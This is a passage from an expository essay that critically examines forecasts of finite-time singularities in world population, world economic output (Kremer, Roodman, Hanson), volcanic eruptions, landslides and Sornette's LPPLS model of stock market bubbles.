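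The new date of 2030 should be treated with some caution as a confirmation of 2026, although Yakovenko presents it as essentially one. He dates the hyperbolic phase from 1700 to 2000, but with his published parameters, the steep curve gives 3.5 billion people in 1960, when there were 3.0 billion, and 8.5 billion in 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. He judges the fit largely on a graph of 1/x, where a gap of this size is hard to see. In 2000 the two values of 1/x are 0.12 and 0.16 per billion, on a scale that has to reach 1.7 to include the population in 1700.

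What does fit the recent data is a modified curve that rounds off the singularity. Yakovenko borrows the method from quantum physics. If H is the value of the steep curve, he sets

1/x = √(1/H² + 1/M²),

where M is a maximum population that he estimates from the data. While H is small compared with M, x stays close to H. As H goes to infinity, x approaches M and can go no higher, so the singularity becomes a peak. The fit gives M = 8.23 billion. It follows the counts well up to the 8.062 billion that the World Bank gives for 2023. Yakovenko says himself that the rounding pushes t_c to a relatively early date, because the steep curve has to pass above the recent population figures. With t_c at 2040 or 2050, he could not fit the data after 2000 in this way at all. The date of 2030 is therefore partly a product of the rounding formula.

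The modified curve is almost symmetrical near its peak, so it also predicts that after 2030 the population should fall as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, which puts the present population at around 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum. He fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations, but they need to rise only 170 million from their 2023 value to pass his maximum, or about two years' growth at the recent pace. He allows that the decline could come a decade or two late without changing his main findings. Hyperbolic growth would still have ended, since that is visible in the counts themselves, but a delay that long would make the predicted peak largely wrong.

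### The day itself

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. In Vienna, researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" on the future of civilisation and the value of such predictions. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that participants discussed whether warning of a catastrophe can help prevent it, with acid rain and the ozone layer as hopeful examples. Some of the coverage got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), for instance, describes the predicted growth as exponential.

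An uneventful 13 November is weak evidence against the formula. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years, and the paper allowed about ten, so the singularity could still come in 2032 or 2036. The population on that date is much stronger evidence. If t_c were ten years later and the rest of the formula unchanged, it would give about 18 billion people in November 2026. This later curve still agreed with the count in 2010, at 6.9 billion against 7.0, but by 2020 it gave 10.9 billion against 7.9. Even the most generous reading of the forecast had therefore failed at least six years before the date.

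One can also solve the formula for t_c using the observed population. The population of 2000 gives 2030, that of 2020 gives 2044, and that of November 2026 gives 2049. The implied date has moved about seven years later for every ten years that have passed, whereas it would stay the same if the population were approaching a singularity.

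## World economic output and the dates 2047 and 2052

Von Foerster and his students had only a loose argument for why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a more exact one that also covers economic output. It combines two older ideas, that technology limits how many people the land can feed and that more people come up with more inventions.

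### More people, more ideas, more people

Let p be population, A the level of technology and Y total output. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer writes

Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Each additional worker adds less than the one before, so output per person falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In his simplest version population adjusts at once, which keeps income at ȳ and gives

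p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give

dp/dt = (g/(1−α))·p².

This is the hyperbolic law with ε = 1, and its singularity is at t_c = (1−α)/(g·p₀), where p₀ is the starting population. Since income per person stays constant, output is proportional to population and becomes infinite on the same date. Kremer notes the infinity in a footnote and says that falling birth rates prevent it.

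The feedback between population and technology does not always produce a singularity. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that an earlier model by Ronald Lee, on which Kremer built, has much the same feedback. But Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so his curves are double exponentials and stay finite at every date.

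Kremer tested his version on population estimates for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, comparing each period's growth rate with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year (standard error 0.03), and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. If technology advanced independently of population, the slope would be zero. Kremer also estimated the exponent ε at 1.03, though other weightings and end dates gave values from 0.91 to 1.43. If growth followed his fitted line from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, population would become infinite in about 36 years, again in 2026.

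Kremer also used geography to test the feedback between population and technology. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. Five regions is a small sample, but it supports the feedback without relying on a long series of ancient growth rates. The support for the exact formula is much weaker. With its rate set to match the Old World, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre in 1500, compared with an estimated 0.36.

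### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette looked for the same acceleration in both population and economic data. They used world population since the year 0, estimates of world output by DeLong (1998), the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, and five other stock indices. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

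That date comes from the population data. For world output, they set t_c at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn and found that a power law described the logarithm of output quite well each time. This result is consistent with a date around the middle of the century but doesn't otherwise support it.

To narrow down the population date, they added an oscillation that speeds up towards t_c, as in Sornette's model of stock market bubbles. The typical error fell by about three quarters, and the best-fit date moved from 2078 to 2056. But the formula now had seven adjustable numbers for a series of at most 19 points, and it had a second solution with t_c in 2079.

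The 10-year margin reflects the spread of repeated fits, not a standard error. Johansen and Sornette fitted eight overlapping versions of the population data, leaving out a few of the earliest or latest points. Seven of the fits gave dates between 2043 and 2062, which is the stated window. The eighth used data up to 1970 and gave 2034, and they set it aside as discrepant. That fit put the singularity 64 years after its last data point, while the fit to data up to October 1999 put it in 2062, still 62 years away.

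The best fit to the Dow Jones gives a similar date, 2053, but it is one of five solutions that Johansen and Sornette accepted after discarding most fits for implausible parameters. The other four gave 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007, and the typical errors of the 2053 and 2046 solutions differ by less than 0.01%. In the 2053 solution, the index stays finite at t_c and only its slope becomes infinite, so this is a different kind of singularity from the one in the population fit.

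Johansen and Sornette interpreted t_c as marking an abrupt change of regime, and suggested outcomes from a severe recession to a balance with nature or a new era of growth in space. They knew that population growth had peaked, in 1970 by their data. They argued that friction and the finite size of a system smooth out every real singularity, and that the peak came 80 years early, which is only 4% of the 2,000 years the data cover. On this reading, continued acceleration would count as an approach to the singularity and a slowdown as entry into the transition, so it is hard to say what observation before 2052 would have counted against the date.

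### Why Roodman added randomness

David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola to economic history. He described it for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), alongside the technical paper. He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

Earlier fits mostly treated history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. If growth depends on size, this can't be quite right, because a shock also affects later growth. An epidemic that kills a tenth of the population leaves fewer people to invent things, which slows later growth and moves t_c later, while a lucky early invention moves t_c earlier. Roodman also found an inconsistency in Kremer's method. If Kremer's equation, with its random errors, holds over five-year steps, combining two of those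 steps doesn't produce the same equation for ten years. This is a problem because the data mix intervals of very different lengths.

Roodman's solution is a stochastic differential equation, which adds a small random shock at every instant. With ε for the exponent that he calls B, it is

dY = (s·Y^(1+ε) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+ε/2)·dW.

The term with s represents reinvested output and produces the acceleration. The rate δ represents productive capacity wearing away, and it is negative in Roodman's fits to world output. The shocks are dW, and σ sets their size. Roodman chose the power of Y in the last term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

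Let X = 1/Y^ε, so that output Y becomes infinite when X first reaches zero. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_c. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls, so runs of the model from the same starting point reach zero at different times. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for t_c, whose median is the date by which output has become infinite in half of the runs.

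### The median of 2047

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives ε = 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median t_c of 2047. Other choices of data give other dates:

| Data | ε | Median t_c |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
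| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The median date, 2047, has a standard error of 8 years. That error covers uncertainty about the parameters, but not the spread of individual runs around the median or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

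The two fits to the preferred series with different end dates are the most informative. The median singularity was 31 years away in the fit ending in 2000 and 28 years away in the fit ending in 2019, so it came three years closer over nineteen years.

Given the size of the economy in 2019, the preferred fit puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 10^−69. This figure assumes that the equation holds, and in the equation nothing can stop a large economy from accelerating. Such probabilities also depend heavily on the data. In Roodman's fit to the full million years, a human economy starting from its size in 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off.

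### How well the model predicts held-out data

Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories, but he had fitted the model to those same figures. In a stricter test, he refitted the model for each observation using only earlier data and checked where the observation fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would come in no particular order.

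For the earliest observations, the fit often had too few data to work, and the results stabilized only around 1500. Later results came in runs, with output higher than the model predicted during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and lower since 1960. In an abstract for another version of the paper, Roodman gives the nineteenth-century surge a p-value of about 0.1, which is unremarkable on its own. The long run of output below the predictions is a bigger problem for the date because it covers the part of the curve closest to the supposed singularity.

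Roodman also applied the model to other series, but warned that a one-variable equation suits them less. The median singularity for population is in 2175. Half the simulated histories of world output per person become infinite by 6600 BCE.

### What Roodman thinks the result means

Roodman offers the fit as an "outside view", a forecast from the long historical pattern, and does not expect infinite output in 2047. Economists who take the "inside view" look at present conditions and expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. He thinks each view should make people less sure of the other.

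Roodman's theoretical argument is that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. In the standard economic model, output grows steadily because the modeller assumes that technology and population grow at fixed rates. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output instead, growth almost always either dies away or accelerates without limit. Yet the richest economies have generally grown steadily. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that explains this steadiness, and doubts that anyone can rule out that it is a temporary departure from the older pattern.

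Roodman also lists what the equation leaves out. Investment and invention take time, but in the equation they take effect instantly. People would change how much they save and invest as growth took off, and production uses up energy and materials. In one simulation where production depletes natural resources, output starts to explode, then resources collapse and output falls to zero. In a draft of July 2020, he describes the fit as evidence "that the human system is unstable", rather than that growth is bound to rise. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date and better supported, although the fit can't show which way the instability would go.

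### How much the ancient data can show

Benjamin Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, objects in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the figures for early history are too unreliable to show that growth followed a hyperbola, and that the fit depends too heavily on the industrial era.

The studies also share much of their data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 book by McEvedy and Jones for his estimates before 1500. Kremer, DeLong and Roodman use the same book for early population, so their agreement about the ancient world is hardly independent confirmation.

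Figures for output are even less reliable. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Kremer replies that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for one period is too low, growth up to the next estimate looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. Roodman replies with the check in the table, where raising or lowering the uncertain figures moved the date by only three or four years. But this check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it shows that their general level hardly affects the date. It does not show whether growth before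 1500 accelerated along a hyperbola.

A calculation from Kremer's data supports Garfinkel's point about the industrial era. If population growth had followed Kremer's fitted slope from the year 1, when there were 170 million people, the population would have become infinite in the twelfth century. Growth did speed up before industrialization, from about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.07% a year between then and 1600, but much more slowly than the slope implies. Kremer attributes some of the shortfall to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and Roodman's model treats such shocks as part of the process. This is a fair defence of the feedback, but it also means that the last few centuries largely determine the slope, and therefore any predicted date.

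### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve, a sum of exponentials, to DeLong's series after replacing the oldest population figures. The curve has three main phases, hunting, farming and industry, and each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. The growth rate is steady within a phase and rises when a faster exponential, previously too small to notice, overtakes the slower one.

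A sum of three exponentials has no singularity. Hanson extrapolates from the sequence of growth phases and suggests that in a fourth phase the economy would double in a matter of days. World output took 19 years to double up to 2019, and a hundredfold speedup would shorten that to about ten weeks. Roodman points out that an endless series of such revolutions would again produce a singularity, as happens when each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction.

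It is hard to distinguish a hyperbola from Hanson's series of growth phases using the long-run data. According to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson plotted world output against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, with waves at the transitions between phases. Recent growth fits Hanson's model better because it has been roughly steady, as his model predicts between transitions, whereas a hyperbola requires growth to keep speeding up. His forecast of a fourth phase is less well supported, since it is based on two earlier transitions. A reply published with Garfinkel's essay adds that both curves are arguably outside views, so a preference for outside views doesn't help choose between them.

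### The slowdown and the "cancelled" singularity

With ε = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, a hyperbola without shocks or depreciation requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. The model can give a date as early as 2047 because its growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy, without using recent growth. Keeping ε but starting from the actual growth rate moves the singularity to about 2069.

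By late 2026 the curve to 2047 requires growth of about 9% a year, roughly three times what the world economy is achieving. (Some listings give the technical paper as Roodman (2026) because he posted it to a preprint server that May. The text still bears the date June 2020 and its data end in 2019, so it isn't a new test.)

The best-known explanation of the slowdown comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019). For most of history, the time the world economy took to double shrank on a trend that pointed to zero in the early twenty-first century, but around 1960 it stopped shrinking. Alexander attributes this to a break in Kremer's loop, in which more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Once people had fewer children as they became richer, more output no longer meant more inventors. Machines such as tractors could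 replace much human labour, but they couldn't invent things.

In Kremer's own model, too, hyperbolic growth can become exponential without any shortage of food or resources. In the fuller version, population takes time to respond, so faster technological progress eventually raises income per person, and at high incomes people have fewer children. If population then levels off, so does the number of inventors, and under his simplest research equation, technology grows at a constant percentage rate.

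The timing fits this explanation well, but the explanation is probably incomplete. Alexander concedes that a growing share of people have become researchers, which should have sped up invention, and that new ideas have become harder to find, which should have slowed it. Output per person need not follow population closely when both are changing.

He argues that AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of inventors. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers directly, without waiting for children to be born and grow up. Growth could then accelerate until something else limited it.

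Even if AI restored the feedback loop, the old dates would not apply. The 2047 estimate uses an exponent and a reinvestment rate from an economy in which people did the inventing. A loop that ran through AI would have its own values for both, and it would start when AI could do most of the research. Data on world output since 10,000 BCE contain no information about those values or that starting point. AI might still cause growth to explode in the 2040s, but the match with Roodman's median would be a coincidence.

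## Forecasting eruptions and landslides from accelerating signals

Volcanoes and unstable slopes suit this kind of forecast better than populations or economies do, because their acceleration can end in a real event. Before many eruptions, small earthquakes become increasingly frequent, and before many landslides, the ground moves faster and faster. Researchers fit a curve with a singularity to the acceleration and use the time of the singularity, t_c, to estimate when the rock will fail. The failure has a recorded date, so they can measure the error of each forecast, and they can repeat the test on other volcanoes, slopes and laboratory samples.

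### Voight's relation and the inverse-rate plot

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a relation between the rate of a warning signal and its acceleration. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, write it as

d²W/dt² = K·(dW/dt)^α,

where W is the running total of the signal, such as the number of earthquakes so far or the distance a slope has moved, and K and α are constants. If x is the rate dW/dt, this is the hyperbolic growth law again, with α = 1 + ε and so q = 1/(α − 1). Measured values of α mostly lie between 1 and 2, and many analysts simply take α = 2, so that q = 1.

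A plausible physical cause of the acceleration is that each crack weakens the rock and shifts its load onto the intact parts, which then crack sooner. Researchers can watch this in the laboratory, where sandstone under a steady load deforms faster and faster until it breaks.

With q = 1, the inverse of the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_c. For earthquakes, the inverse rate is the average time between them. Suppose this gap is 5 hours at the start, 4 hours on day 10, 3 hours on day 20 and 2 hours on day 30. It shrinks by an hour every ten days, so the line reaches zero on day 50, and an observer on day 30 would forecast an eruption in 20 days. The date is much harder to see from the corresponding daily counts, which are 4.8, 6, 8 and 12.

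This procedure is called the failure forecast method. If q is not 1, the analyst raises the rate to the power −1/q before drawing the line. In 1985, Fukuzono had already used the inverse velocity of slopes to predict when landslides would occur.

### The rock breaks first

On the line in the example, earthquakes are 6 minutes apart one day before t_c, 15 seconds apart one hour before, and a quarter of a second apart one minute before. The physical rate never becomes infinite, because the material breaks first and the equation no longer describes it afterwards.

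Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2018), in *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes*, studied the 24 hours before a large explosion at Tungurahua, a volcano in Ecuador, on 14 July 2013. The gaps between earthquakes shrank from more than 10 minutes to less than 10 seconds, and were still 8 to 9 seconds when the explosion began. The earthquake rate followed a hyperbola with q of about 1.05. Fits made after the event put t_c about an hour later than the explosion, within their margin of error.

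Tungurahua also shows that the most useful readings can be the hardest to get. The shaking from each earthquake lasted 20 to 30 seconds, so from about 200 minutes before the explosion the individual records merged into continuous tremor. Analysts could no longer count every earthquake, which made the rate look too low and pushed the estimated t_c later. Over the whole day, the observatory's catalogue contained only 427 of the 960 earthquakes that Bell and colleagues found by searching the recordings by hand.

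A good fit does not confirm the physical explanation. The usual theory involves cracks spread through a large volume of rock, but the Tungurahua earthquakes were so alike that they probably came from repeated slip at one place in or near the volcano's conduit. Bell and colleagues conclude that different physical processes can produce the same curve.

### Accuracy when the curve is correct

Simulations can test the method separately from the theory, because the true date is known and the data follow the curve by construction. In their 2011 evaluation, Bell and colleagues simulated 200 records of ground deformation with t_c on day 1,000 and small measurement errors. In the last third of the period, the failure forecast method gave dates that were too early for every record.

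Taking inverses causes this error. Suppose a volcano has 5 earthquakes a day on average, and an observer counts 3 on one day and 7 on the next. The counts average 5, but the corresponding gaps between earthquakes are 8 hours and 3.4 hours, which average 5.7 hours instead of 4.8. At 50 earthquakes a day, counts of 43 and 57 give an average gap that is only 2% too long. Noise therefore raises the early part of the inverse-rate line much more than the late part, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon.

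Bell and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to the rates themselves, with a statistical model suited to the errors in the data. This removed nearly all the bias in their simulations and gave better dates for two sandstone samples. For the eruption of Etna in September 1989, however, both methods gave dates that were too early, and the older one routinely gave dates that had already passed when the forecast was made. They attribute the older method's poor performance to its treatment of errors and not to Voight's relation. The simulations support this, but the remaining error at Etna suggests that the relation may not have held exactly there.

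Even an unbiased method can miss the eruption date by weeks. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) tests forecasts on simulated volcanoes that follow the curve perfectly for 500 days before erupting. With 25 days to go, one forecast in ten was off by more than 8 days when the exponent was known, and by more than 18 days when it had to be estimated from the data. An 18-day error could put the eruption one week or six weeks away. There were false alarms even under these ideal conditions, and the errors were larger for real eruptions, which departed systematically from the curve.

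### Replaying recorded eruptions

*Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) points out that most published applications of the method are fits made after the eruption. An analyst who knows the eruption date also knows which acceleration to fit, and can choose the signal and starting point that work best. A fairer test is to replay the recordings and use only the data available at each moment.

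In *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method with a Bayesian approach* (2015), Boué, Lesage and colleagues designed a program that recognises and classifies earthquakes automatically, then calculates a probability distribution for t_c each time new data arrive. They consider a forecast reliable if the distribution is narrow and its position changes little between updates. They tested this on explosions at Volcán de Colima in Mexico. When the earthquakes accelerated in a single phase, the forecasts became accurate after about 80% of the sequence. For a ten-day acceleration, that would leave two days' warning, but nobody can know at the time that 80% has passed. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast.

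In *Performance of the ‘material Failure Forecast Method’ in real-time situations*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016) reported a larger test on 64 sequences before eruptions at Colima, Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion and Merapi on Java. They found that 62% of the sequences were suitable for the method. In hindsight, with the complete sequences, it successfully forecast half of the eruptions, but with only the data available at the time it forecast 36%, about 23 of the 64.

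In the cases that met the reliability criteria, 83% of the real-time forecasts succeeded. This is encouraging because forecasters can check the criteria before an eruption. But all 64 sequences ended in an eruption, so 83% is not the chance that an eruption will follow a forecast that looks reliable. Estimating that chance would require applying the same criteria to accelerations that died away.

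In *Predictability of volcano eruption*, Grasso and Zaliapin (2004) tested a much simpler method, issuing five-day alarms based on the daily number of earthquakes at a basaltic volcano, averaged over five days. The alarms caught 65% of eruptions while active less than 20% of the time, although many were false. Random alarms covering a fifth of the time would catch only about a fifth of eruptions. Earthquake counts can therefore give useful warnings without a fitted singularity, but this result is not directly comparable with that of Boué and colleagues, whose method has to give a date.

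### Slopes that move in bursts

Landslides often accelerate in bursts separated by ever shorter pauses. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Log‐Periodic Power Law Singularities in Landslide Dynamics*, describe 52 such crises with the LPPLS model, which adds oscillations to the power law. According to *Predictability of catastrophic events*, the idea came from the cracking sounds of a pressure tank for the European Ariane rocket, and Sornette later applied it to other systems, including financial markets. In the model, a slope's velocity becomes infinite at t_c, but its total movement stays finite.

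The retrospective evidence is extensive. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* reports that the model has been checked on 109 past events, in work that covers landslides, rockbursts, glaciers and volcanoes. *Towards Landslide Predictions* reports that a different model, based on friction, also did well in hindsight on the Vaiont landslide in Italy, with dates accurate to about one day, up to 20 days before the collapse.

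*A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning using complementary statistical physics-based diagnostics* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) moved closer to real forecasting by replaying the records of three slopes. One was Preonzo in Switzerland, where about 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May 2012. In late April, the model gave only a broad range of dates. The estimates changed erratically as new data came in, then settled somewhat in early May. On the day before the collapse, the distribution had a sharp peak close to the actual time, but even then Lei and Sornette describe the agreement between successive forecasts as transient.

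Veslemannen in Norway collapsed on 5 September 2019. Two months earlier, estimates of the collapse date were widely scattered. They converged and diverged several times, and stayed close to the true date only in the final weeks, when the velocities were also a clear warning.

In the warning scheme that Lei and Sornette propose, the level rises from green to yellow when fast movements become more common relative to slow ones. It rises to orange when some velocities at one sensor are too high to belong to the usual distribution, and to red when this happens at many sensors. A stable t_c can strengthen a warning but cannot trigger one, because the fitted date is more sensitive to noise and to the details of the fit than the velocity distribution is. For Preonzo, the scheme gives yellow on 20 April, orange on 3 May and red on 9 May, six days before the collapse. The authorities had evacuated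 people in time using velocity thresholds, without needing an exact date.

### Accelerations that led to nothing

The record of false alarms at Veslemannen is unusually clear. Between 2014 and 2019 the Norwegian authorities issued 16 red alarms and repeatedly evacuated the area below the slope. Fifteen of the alarms passed without a collapse. The alarms were based on velocity thresholds and expert judgement, so they don't count as failures of fitted singularities, but they show how often a slope can speed up and then slow down again. The rock moved mainly in late summer and autumn, when thawing and water loosened it, so part of the acceleration came from the weather rather than from the rock's own progress towards failure.

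In the replay, Lei and Sornette's scheme reached red only about three weeks before the collapse, which would have avoided the earlier false red alarms in the replayed period. However, it stayed mostly at orange from November 2018 until mid-August 2019, a long time to keep people ready to evacuate. Lei and Sornette also knew the outcomes when they designed the scheme, and all three of their slopes eventually collapsed.

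La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps, accelerated and then slowed after 1988. *Towards Landslide Predictions* suggests that the sliding surface may have changed, altering the friction and therefore the law governing the slope's movement. When such a change prevents a collapse, any collapse date predicted from earlier data will be wrong, however much data there is.

For volcanoes, it is also uncertain what event t_c refers to. In *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement data*, Bevilacqua and Patra (2020) estimated failure times from eleven GPS stations at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area in Italy where the ground has been rising since 2005. They call it "speculative" to treat these times as eruption dates. Rock can fail without magma reaching the surface, so even a correct failure time may not be the date of an eruption.

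### Sealed forecasts at Axial Seamount

Recording a forecast before the event and publishing it whatever happens is the strongest protection against hindsight. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* does this for an undersea volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon. Lei, Sornette and their colleagues issued twelve sealed forecasts between 8 November 2025 and 8 November 2026. For each, they published a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if a single character of the document does. They plan to release the documents after the next eruption, or at a later date if the forecasts prove wrong. Readers can then use the hashes to check whether any are missing or altered.

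The design leaves some room for judgement because the team intends to set the criteria for a successful forecast only after releasing the documents. It may also adjust the model in the meantime, though it promises to record any changes. All twelve forecasts concern the same upcoming eruption, so they will test the method on only one event.

Researchers successfully forecast Axial's 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, within a one-year window, without using a singularity. They based the forecast on how the seafloor had swelled before. Later forecasts by the same technique were unreliable because the rate of swelling varied. When the team updated its document on 10 November 2026, the next eruption had not occurred and all twelve forecasts remained sealed.

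## Sornette's model of stock market bubbles

The LPPLS model that Lei and Sornette apply to landslides is better known for its use in finance. Didier Sornette, a physicist who later worked at ETH Zurich, developed it with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit in the late 1990s. In the model, a bubble is a period when a price grows faster than exponentially, and t_c is the date by which that growth must end.

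Economists more often define a bubble as a price far above an asset's fundamental value, but nobody knows this value precisely. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) illustrates this with a standard formula, which divides a share's expected dividend by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of 100 and growth of 4%, the share is worth 2,500 to investors who require 8% and 5,000 to those who require 6%, so its price can double without a bubble. A definition based on the shape of the price's growth doesn't require knowing the fundamental value.

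### Imitation and the risk of a crash

On most days, buyers and sellers roughly balance, but in a crash many people who don't know each other sell at the same time, often without any news that explains it. *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) attributes this to imitation. Each trader relies partly on a private hunch and partly on the opinions of a few friends and colleagues. Opinions stay mixed while imitation is weak, but as it gets stronger, agreement spreads further through the network of traders, until nearly everyone may decide to sell at once. The model therefore treats a crash as a moment of unusual order in the market, although people usually describe it as chaos.

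The danger is measured by the hazard rate h, the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now if it has not happened yet. Johansen and colleagues assume that

dh/dt = a·h^δ, with δ greater than 1.

This is the hyperbolic growth law with δ = 1 + ε, applied to the risk of a crash rather than the price. The risk becomes infinite at t_c, with exponent q = 1/(δ − 1). For the price to stay finite, q must be below 1, so δ must be above 2. Johansen and colleagues interpret δ − 1 as the number of other traders who effectively influence a typical trader, so this number must be more than one.

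This equation is an assumption about the market as a whole. *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (Seyrich and Sornette, 2016) obtains a similar singularity from a model of individual traders. Connected traders form clusters that share an opinion, and the crash risk depends especially on the large clusters. This risk grows without bound as the density of traders in the network approaches a threshold. The simulations show that imitation can produce the assumed curve, but not that real markets work this way.

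### Why the price has to accelerate

The model also contains rational investors who know the risk. They hold the asset only if its growth while there is no crash makes up for what they expect to lose in one. If a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price, the price has to grow at the rate

μ = κ·h.

Suppose a crash would cost 25%, and the crash risk is 8% a month divided by the square root of the number of months left:

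| Time left until t_c | Crash risk, per month | Price growth, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 months | 4% | 1% |
| 1 month | 8% | 2% |
| about 2 days | 32% | 8% |

The price rises faster because the danger of a crash is rising. Some critics objected that investors in this model make no profit on average, so they have no reason to buy. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, reply that the average includes the crashes, and that investors do make a profit while the bubble lasts. Even investors who know t_c exactly can't beat the market on average, because the extra growth only pays them for the risk.

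In the example, the price rises by 17% over the 16 months and is finite at t_c, where only its slope and the crash risk are infinite. It rises by about 1% over the last two days, and a stock index may move that much on an ordinary day. The approach to a singularity is therefore much harder to see in prices than in the earthquakes at Tungurahua, where the rate itself rose more than sixtyfold.

(Johansen and colleagues also describe a version in which a higher price increases the crash risk. In that version the price itself becomes infinite at t_c.)

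### What can happen at t_c

With the numbers in the table, the bubble has a 47% chance of crashing before t_c and a 53% chance of reaching t_c without a crash.

The single most probable time for a crash is t_c, when the crash risk per day is highest. But the earlier period has many more days, so in the example the chance of a crash is 9% in the last month and 38% in the fifteen months before that. Johansen and colleagues describe an earlier crash as "not very likely", which is true here of any particular early day but not of the early period as a whole.

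The bubble ends at t_c even if no crash has happened by then. *Critical Market Crashes* allows for a smooth landing, and *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) defines t_c as the change to another regime, which need not begin with a crash. A single bubble is therefore a weak test of the model, because the model allows for an early crash, a crash at t_c or no crash at all. A stronger test would check across many bubbles whether crashes become more frequent as t_c approaches.

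The model also applies only to crashes that follow bubbles. Sornette and colleagues cite a count of 49 exceptionally large market falls, of which 25 followed bubbles and 22 came from outside events that the model cannot predict.

### The formula and its seven parameters

Adding up the growth over time, and allowing the crash risk to oscillate as it rises, gives the LPPLS formula for the expected price P:

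ln P = A + B·(t_c − t)^m + C·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| t_c | the date on which the bubble ends |
| A | the logarithm of the price at t_c |
| B | the size of the overall rise (negative in a bubble, because the price climbs towards its value at t_c) |
| m | how strongly the rise is concentrated near t_c |
| C | the size of the oscillations |
| ω | how quickly the oscillations shorten |
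| φ | the dates of the peaks and troughs |

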